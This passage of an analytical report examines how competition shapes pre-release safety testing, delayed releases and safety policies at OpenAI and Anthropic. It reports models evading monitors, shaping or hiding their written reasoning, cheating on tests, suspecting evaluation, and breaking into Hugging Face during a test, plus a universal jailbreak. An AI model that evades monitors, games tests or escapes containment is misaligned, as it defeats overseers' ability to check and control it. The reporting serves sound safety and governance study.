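### The release after OpenAI's "code red"

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case in which a rival may have changed a release date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to wide praise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" two weeks later, a call for employees to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3* reports that the company paused other projects and moved teams to speed up development. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month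 after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors, according to unnamed sources in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the "code red" response to Google had helped with the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. OpenAI also said that selected customers, including Shopify and Zoom, had been trying the model for several weeks. Kahn points out that the model must therefore have existed before the code red.

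Both accounts could be true, because a company can bring forward the release of a finished model, in this case by at most 20 days. The customers' trials don't show how long OpenAI spent on safety tests, because companies like these mainly check how well a model does their work. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later date to allow time to improve the model, but that work might not have included safety testing. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

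API sales may also have had little to do with the hurry. Altman's memo came as ChatGPT was losing traffic and OpenAI feared losing consumers to Google, and the extra resources went to ChatGPT. But OpenAI also had reason to win back programmers who preferred Claude, so competition for both groups pushed it to release quickly.

### Tests that ended without a conclusion

For three releases in 2026, outside testers explained what they could not establish. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the release. It had less time than those dates suggest and declined to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

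AISI got further with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of request. The safeguards mattered because the model could carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. (Anthropic had withheld a model with similar abilities.) OpenAI said that it fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The short test found a serious problem, but outsiders lacked the time or access for a proper second test.

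Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. It found little of either, but in half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The next table separates the three claims for all the releases above.

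| Release | Short window | Competition caused it | Testers missed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | – | Not documented |
| GPT-4o | Reported, but OpenAI's dates differ | Not documented | Not documented |
| o1-preview, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
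| o3 | Reported by eight people; METR had about three weeks | Alleged by anonymous sources | One test left out, no missed danger documented |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two to three weeks of testing | Not documented | Not documented |
| GPT-5.2 | Not documented | Earlier date reported, OpenAI disputes the cause | Not documented |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Documented | Not documented | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
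| GPT-5.5 | Documented | Not documented | AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Documented | Not documented | Apollo couldn't interpret its low rates |

There is strong evidence that testing periods were short, and much of it comes from the developers themselves. No case has good evidence for all three claims, partly because the other two are hard to document. Companies decide on release dates in private, and a fault that nobody has found leaves no record.

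A short testing window may also have causes other than competition. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testing takes up employees' time and increases the risk of leaks. An evaluator that works for several developers could unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another. A developer could therefore limit outsiders to a week even if it planned to wait another month before release.

### What evaluators can do in three weeks

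With three weeks or less of access, evaluators mostly have to rely on existing tests, which give a rough idea of how capable a model is. Longer access mainly helps them work out why a model failed. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, or because the software connecting it to the test computer is faulty. Charnock and colleagues use the term scaffold for the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work over many steps. Building a scaffold for a new model takes time, and so does rerunning the tests each time the scaffold is improved.

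METR had six days to test o1-preview in 2024. Small changes to the model's scaffold produced large improvements, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR couldn't set a confident upper limit on what the model could do. Evaluators who run out of time at this stage are likely to underestimate a model. Extra time can also correct overestimates by showing that an alarming result came from a badly designed test, which would benefit developers too.

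Testers also need many runs to detect rare behavior. In one of Apollo's tests of Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of producing at least one case. Apollo could do so many runs because it had high-capacity access for two of its three days. A short testing period with high-capacity access can therefore reveal more than a long one without it.

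Many testers don't have such access. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some had days instead of weeks for testing and often shared a single usage-limited API connection with other testers. Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks, each attempted ten times, and every attempt uses a million tokens. At a limit of a million tokens a minute, a tester with its own connection would finish in about 33 hours. If four groups shared the limit equally, each would need more than five and a half days, most of a one-week window.

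Money also limits testing, however long testers have with a model. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a developer wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious software flaws unknown to the public. Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says evaluators get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator may worry that complaining publicly about a three-day window will lose it access to the next model. If so, the published complaints understate the problem. But developers also have a reason to keep evaluators whose approval customers and governments trust.

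A larger team can also do more testing in the same number of days. Testers who publish how long they had to test a model rarely publish their staff hours or token limits, so it is hard to tell how much work they could do in that time.

### How developers defend shorter windows

OpenAI's main reply to the o3 report was that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks and found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour as with its predecessor. OpenAI also ran automated attacks that tried to hide malicious instructions in material the model read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate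 fell about 18-fold.

A model trained against an automated attacker is likely to do well against that same attacker, so OpenAI took half of the prompts in its jailbreak tests from one it hadn't used in training. But automated attackers may still miss methods that a person would think of. OpenAI was already defending its use of automation in April 2025, and a year later human experts still found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within a working day. Running more tests also doesn't help much if the model detects that it is being tested.

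Companies can also start testing before a model is finished, on versions known as checkpoints. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its checkpoints were almost identical to the released models, while a former technical employee called the practice bad. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, red-teaming and two persuasion studies used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI then made small improvements through post-training, judged that the earlier results still applied, and ran all its other evaluations on the final model.

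How much this matters depends on what the test measures. A checkpoint with the same underlying model probably has most of the final version's scientific knowledge, so testing it can give a good idea of whether the final version could help make a weapon. But post-training can raise a model's abilities a great deal, and it also determines which requests the model refuses, so even a small change can make a test of safeguards out of date. A developer can reduce this risk by repeating the most important tests on the final version. OpenAI did some of this with Astra by checking that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked, though such checks do not find new weaknesses.

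Another defence is that frequent releases differ less from one another, so each needs less new testing. OpenAI published safety documentation for five sets of models in 75 days:

- September 3, 2026: GPT-6 Astra
- September 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, as an appendix to Astra's card
- October 7: updated versions of Sol and Luna, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)
- October 26: GPT-6.1 Terra, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)
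- November 17: GPT-6.2, in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)

The releases are 15 to 22 days apart, but a full testing period of 20 business days takes four weeks. An outside group with only one team couldn't test each release for the full period without falling behind.

Charnock and colleagues partly accept this defence. They consider basic access suitable for a minor update but recommend deeper access when abilities jump. OpenAI also tested its smaller releases, and Terra's addendum has sections on jailbreaks, malicious instructions and deception. But small improvements compound. If five successive releases are each 10% better than the previous one at some dangerous task, the last is 61% better than the model before the first. A developer should therefore compare each new model with the last one that evaluators tested thoroughly, not just with the previous release. Some steps are also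 large, such as Astra, which was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework.

Developers can also watch for problems after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that run from training to customer use. The company monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, and it can ban the accounts of users who try to misuse a model. API access makes this possible, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or stop its use on other people's computers.

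Monitoring lets a developer earn money while it looks for faults, which makes it especially attractive when its lead over competitors is short. Customers and the public bear the risk in the meantime. That may be acceptable for false or offensive answers, which a company can correct within days, but a successful cyberattack may be over before anyone reviews the records. Monitoring may also become less reliable. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In other tests, Astra shaped its written reasoning on request 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI is confident in the release because it found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules, but it also says there is a limit to how much further loss of monitoring it will accept.

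### When the test itself causes harm

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The harm happened before release, so delaying the release couldn't have prevented it. More testing without better isolation might have given the models more chances to get out.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, such as whether monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to a warning. Outsiders who receive a finished model through an API can't examine those procedures. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, wrote, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

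OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, monitoring of all work in which Astra uses tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a programming agent. It paused work that didn't meet the new rules. Apollo's three days with Astra don't include any of this testing. People who judge a developer only by how long outsiders had the model before release could think it careless when it had studied the model carefully for months during training. They could also overlook months of dangerous internal use because outsiders then got four weeks with the model.

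Apollo and OpenAI began trying a different arrangement in November 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, examining training and internal use as well as test results. That is roughly 520 working days of staff time, compared with 18 if the same six people had three days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers similar agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

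Evaluators who are given more time may still get limited access. Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise. Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about the scope of the assessment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had limited it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding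 even after four months. The public knows about the dispute partly because the agreement lets Apollo describe the conditions and limits of its work.

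## Releases that were delayed, restricted or withheld

Outside testers often get only days with a new model, yet developers have held some models back for weeks or months. If delay is so expensive, these decisions need an explanation. Holding a model back is good evidence that a company put safety ahead of sales only if the company lost something by waiting and had no other reason to wait.

### Claude in 2022 and an open-weight model in 2025

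Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, the company explained that it was wary of demonstrating frontier capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress in the field. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Anthropic had begun to offer Claude because, it said, the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

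Nobody can say how much Anthropic lost by holding Claude back. ChatGPT became the best-known chat application, and Claude might have taken that position if it had come out first. But Anthropic was a small startup that might not have had the computers to serve so many people, and it had no API customers who could leave. It released Claude soon after a rival had released a product, so the case fits the theory that a company can hold back while nobody else is selling.

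In 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Announcing the first delay in June, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's researchers had done something unexpected that was worth waiting for. On July 11, shortly before the new launch date, he announced a second delay to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks late.

A developer can't recall an open-weight model if a fault appears, and anyone who downloads it can train it further to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore did this kind of training itself before releasing gpt-oss. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" danger level. OpenAI had reportedly left out this kind of test for o3.

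Delaying gpt-oss by three weeks probably cost OpenAI little income. The model came close to OpenAI's o4-mini on some benchmarks, and other companies could sell access to it, so it could even take customers from OpenAI's API. OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to wait. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay, though there is no public evidence that this affected the decision.

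### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it wouldn't sell to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* studies this kind of pre-release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

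By early June, the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. The table compares their prices with the price that the vendor WaveSpeed gives for Claude Opus 4.6 and with the current terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The last column uses the contract summary from the start of the report, with 40,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens.

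| Model and release (2026) | Who could use it | Input / output price, per million tokens | Contract summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Anyone | $5 / $25 | $0.40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | $25 / $125 | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Anyone | $10 / $50 | $0.80 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Vetted partners | $10 / $50 | $0.80 |
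| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists | $8 / $40 | $0.64 |

Outsiders' results support Anthropic's concern about hacking. Askayo, in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in software. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's own safety framework didn't require it to withhold the model.

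Amodei later listed the delay among nine safety decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The extra delay was probably closer to two months, from April to the public release in June, than to four. Anthropic first had models of this class in February, but every developer needs some time between training a model and selling it.

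Fable 5's later sales give a rough idea of how much revenue Anthropic lost in those two months. In July, the model accounted for about a fifth of what Vercel's customers spent on Anthropic's models. If a public Mythos had taken the same share of all Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter, it would have brought in about $780 million a month. The loss was smaller, perhaps much smaller, because many customers who would have paid for Mythos paid for Opus models instead. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter while its best model was not generally available.

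The delay also disadvantaged customers outside the programme, who had to use a weaker model. A small software company that Anthropic hadn't selected, for example, couldn't use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own software. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking abilities, to the public. That made Anthropic's restriction less protective and gave the company a stronger reason to end it.

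Anthropic seems to have been in a hurry to release Fable 5. It wrote that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Filters send requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist may be unable to use the new model for most of their work. A broad filter is quicker to build than one that can distinguish a vaccine researcher's requests from a terrorist's, so Anthropic could release the model sooner, but at some customers' inconvenience.

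Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking these filters, but they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window, and Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that nobody could rule out such jailbreaks completely, and said it aimed to make them so slow and laborious that it could catch them.

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then decided to release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Apollo Research still got only three days with the model, so a delayed release doesn't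 always give outside testers more time.

### How a restricted model can still make money

A developer can charge a few customers a high price. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.6, and a bank that fears a break-in might pay that. But Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in free use. An equal split among the first 50 or so organisations would give each about $2 million, enough for a million jobs the size of the contract summary, so many partners may have paid nothing. 200 partners would each have had to spend $3.9 million a month to match the $780 million a month in the rough estimate above.

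A restricted release can also advertise the company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, introduced Fable 5 as a version of a model that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release, which makes the product sound powerful. Fudan University argues that Anthropic has built a story about safety that reinforces its market position. It is hard to tell how many sales this publicity brought in, because Anthropic's revenue had been growing almost as fast before the restricted release.

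The largest benefit of a model may come from using it inside the company, because a model that helps to build its successor can recover its cost without being sold. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it regularly trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which a critic puts the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads" at 26%.

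### Other reasons to hold a model back

A shortage of computers may be part of why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but it doesn't explain why the company turned away customers who would have paid and chose partners by the software they maintained. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge separately after that until it had enough capacity. Serving Mythos Preview to everyone in April might have been even harder. But a company that is short of chips can raise its price until demand fits its capacity, and Anthropic had already set a very high price.

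Anthropic also called Mythos Preview "very expensive for us to serve" in a leaked draft quoted by WaveSpeed. By June, it was selling a model of similar or greater ability for 60% less, so waiting gave it time to find a cheaper way to offer these capabilities or to accept a lower margin. But high costs alone don't usually stop a company from selling a model. OpenAI sold GPT-4.5 to anyone willing to pay three times Mythos Preview's input price.

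Restricted access also makes copying harder, because a rival can't easily distill a model that only vetted organisations can use. Anthropic evidently worried about copying, since it built a filter against distillation into Fable 5. But copying probably wasn't its main concern, because that would have given it little reason to block hacking and most biology too. The protection may not have lasted long. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and by October it said that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses.

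Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list cost Anthropic a lot, but he thinks other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several of them. The danger of hacking best explains the details of the Mythos release, including who got access and which safeguards came before the public release. The high serving cost and the shortage of computers probably made limiting access cheaper for Anthropic than for a company with idle chips and a model that cost little to run.

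### A training run that started late

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights (parameters). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth.

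On November 30, Amodei announced what may be the same delay. Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could first work on its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

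*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a release, but Anthropic hasn't trained the model yet. The passages it quotes from Amodei are about other models. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited employees' use of another while it strengthened its monitoring.

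Estimates of the six-week delay's effect differ widely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that the pause delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

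Both could be right, because they measure different things. Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the new model, which matters to Anthropic's sales. But its researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, so the finished model may be better and the field as a whole loses little time.

Anthropic has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to guard a model's weights, which are among its most valuable assets. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. The delay may also have freed some chips while Anthropic was renting extra computers at high prices, though there is no evidence that it waited for this reason. Because the delay came before training, it gives testers no extra time with the finished model.

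### Models that may never go on sale

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

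The sources gave two main reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating. Testers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

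An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the delayed training run and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, disputed that the problem exists. But the sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these fears are among thousands of employees. Several sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety, so they didn't expect staff objections alone to keep the models unreleased.

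One proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use. Criminals couldn't buy access to plan an attack, and a customer couldn't connect the model to a hospital's computers and discover a fault there. Anthropic's spokesperson gave the main objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spy could still steal it, or it could break out by itself, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations to add monitoring after models from both companies reached real computer systems in this way.

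Staff also use internal models for important work. If an internal model writes the code and generates the data for its successor, an unnoticed fault could carry over into models that customers use. Outsiders have fewer chances to find such a fault because the company has no release date by which it must show them the model.

Keeping the strongest models for internal use also weakens the link between API income and capability. Customers can compare only the models they can buy, so if two developers each withhold their strongest model, the prices they can charge depend on the gap between the weaker models they sell. An improvement to an internal model earns nothing from the API until some of it reaches a product. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies sell products for science, mathematics or business that use the strongest models without giving customers direct access to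 them. For example, a drug company might pay for a promising molecule instead of tokens.

Developers would still be under pressure to move fast, but at an earlier stage. Suppose an internal model helps its developer finish the next product four weeks sooner, and that product earns an extra $50 million a week. The internal model is worth $200 million to the developer if rivals don't speed up too. Each week of testing before employees may use the model delays that benefit, just as testing before a release delays sales.

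Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks, compared with two or three days for the late training run. By this estimate, a short pause in internal use slows a developer more than a much longer pause in training, which also makes it harder to sustain if rivals don't do the same.

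## Company policies, agreements and laws on testing before release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written policies that make some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. These policies are good evidence that the companies expect competitive pressure, because a developer has little to gain by announcing that competition might weaken its safeguards. They are weaker evidence of how competition affects testing, since a company can expect pressure and still resist it.

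### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires when it finds them. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", it may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI said that before doing so, it would:

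- confirm rigorously that the risks had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can use another. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone break into a company network, refusing the same request may only send the customer to the rival. But a second unprotected model can still increase the danger if it is better or cheaper than the first. The rival might also fix its safeguards a month later, leaving OpenAI's model the easier one to misuse.

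Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI required an 8, and a rival released a model with a 3. The last condition would let OpenAI lower its requirement only to just above 3, so two developers with the same clause couldn't keep undercutting each other. The least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

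The clause in OpenAI's framework covers safeguards rather than testing time. The framework sets no minimum number of days for a test, so OpenAI could shorten one without invoking the clause or telling anyone.

Google DeepMind's policy is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't name an event that would trigger a change. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews beyond models that customers can buy to some large internal deployments.

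OpenAI has since added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and the European code of practice. It still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, including precautions that go beyond the law. The two frameworks can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on how much computing went into a model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

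Anthropic used to have a stricter rule, which applied regardless of what anyone else was doing. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level.

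Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed politics, writing that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth, while discussion of safety had made little headway at the federal level.

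Kaplan's argument is a company's own statement of the theory of preemption. It depends on the assumption that rivals would carry on as before if Anthropic stopped, which is plausible for a developer with several close competitors. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *TIME* reported that Anthropic promised to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

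The leading company loses less by waiting than a company behind it does, so this condition makes economic sense. It also means a company in second place doesn't have to delay, however dangerous its model is. If the top two developers each believe the other is ahead, neither has to delay. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the conditions are met.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless, and that many expected Anthropic to avoid doing anything that would interfere much with its business. He also relays the question of why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't keep it.

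The prediction about Anthropic's business now looks too pessimistic, because the company has since restricted a model and postponed a training run at some commercial cost. But Anthropic did so voluntarily, and a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on voluntary restraint as it could on a binding promise. Anthropic also keeps revising the policy's wording, and lists versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 as taking effect within 13 weeks of version 3.0.

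### Proposals to slow down together

If companies find it hard to stop alone, they could slow down together, as Amodei (2026) proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his proposal, companies keep training models but take adequate time to make them safe, and outside evaluators confirm this. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour, so he expects an extra year or two of research on them to greatly reduce the danger.

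Under the first step of the plan, each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company. Under the second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Under the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outside evaluators could make the later agreements possible, because a developer is unlikely to hold back if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. However, having evaluators doesn't reduce what a developer loses by waiting.

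In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to the industry policing itself. He points out that the proposal comes from Anthropic, which he describes as ahead of its competitors. A leader does have a selfish reason to favour a common speed limit, since it can protect a lead. That is a reason to let someone else set the limit, but it doesn't make the limit a bad idea. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both responded favourably to the proposal.

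*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic already applies a small version of the speed limit by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model in capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that the proposed legal restriction would last 60 to 90 days.

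A rule of this kind limits a developer's internal use of a model but not its sale, so the developer could still earn money from the model during the wait. This might even make an early release more attractive. But testers could use those weeks without delaying research that the rule already prohibits.

Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies usually become interested in a practice once a few candidates mention it. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers can matter more to a developer than many small customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries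 that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also notes that the strategy requires Anthropic to race for capability, which leads others to race too.

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

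If several developers reached a cap, none could charge for a better model, so they would have to compete on price, speed or reliability. Whenever the cap rose, the first developer to prove its safeguards would take the lead. This would reward fast safety work if the required proof were demanding, but otherwise it would reward hasty paperwork. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal does leave open how much developers would have to slow down, since it includes neither a number nor a body to enforce it.

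A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure for such limits, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. The measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, its perplexity is

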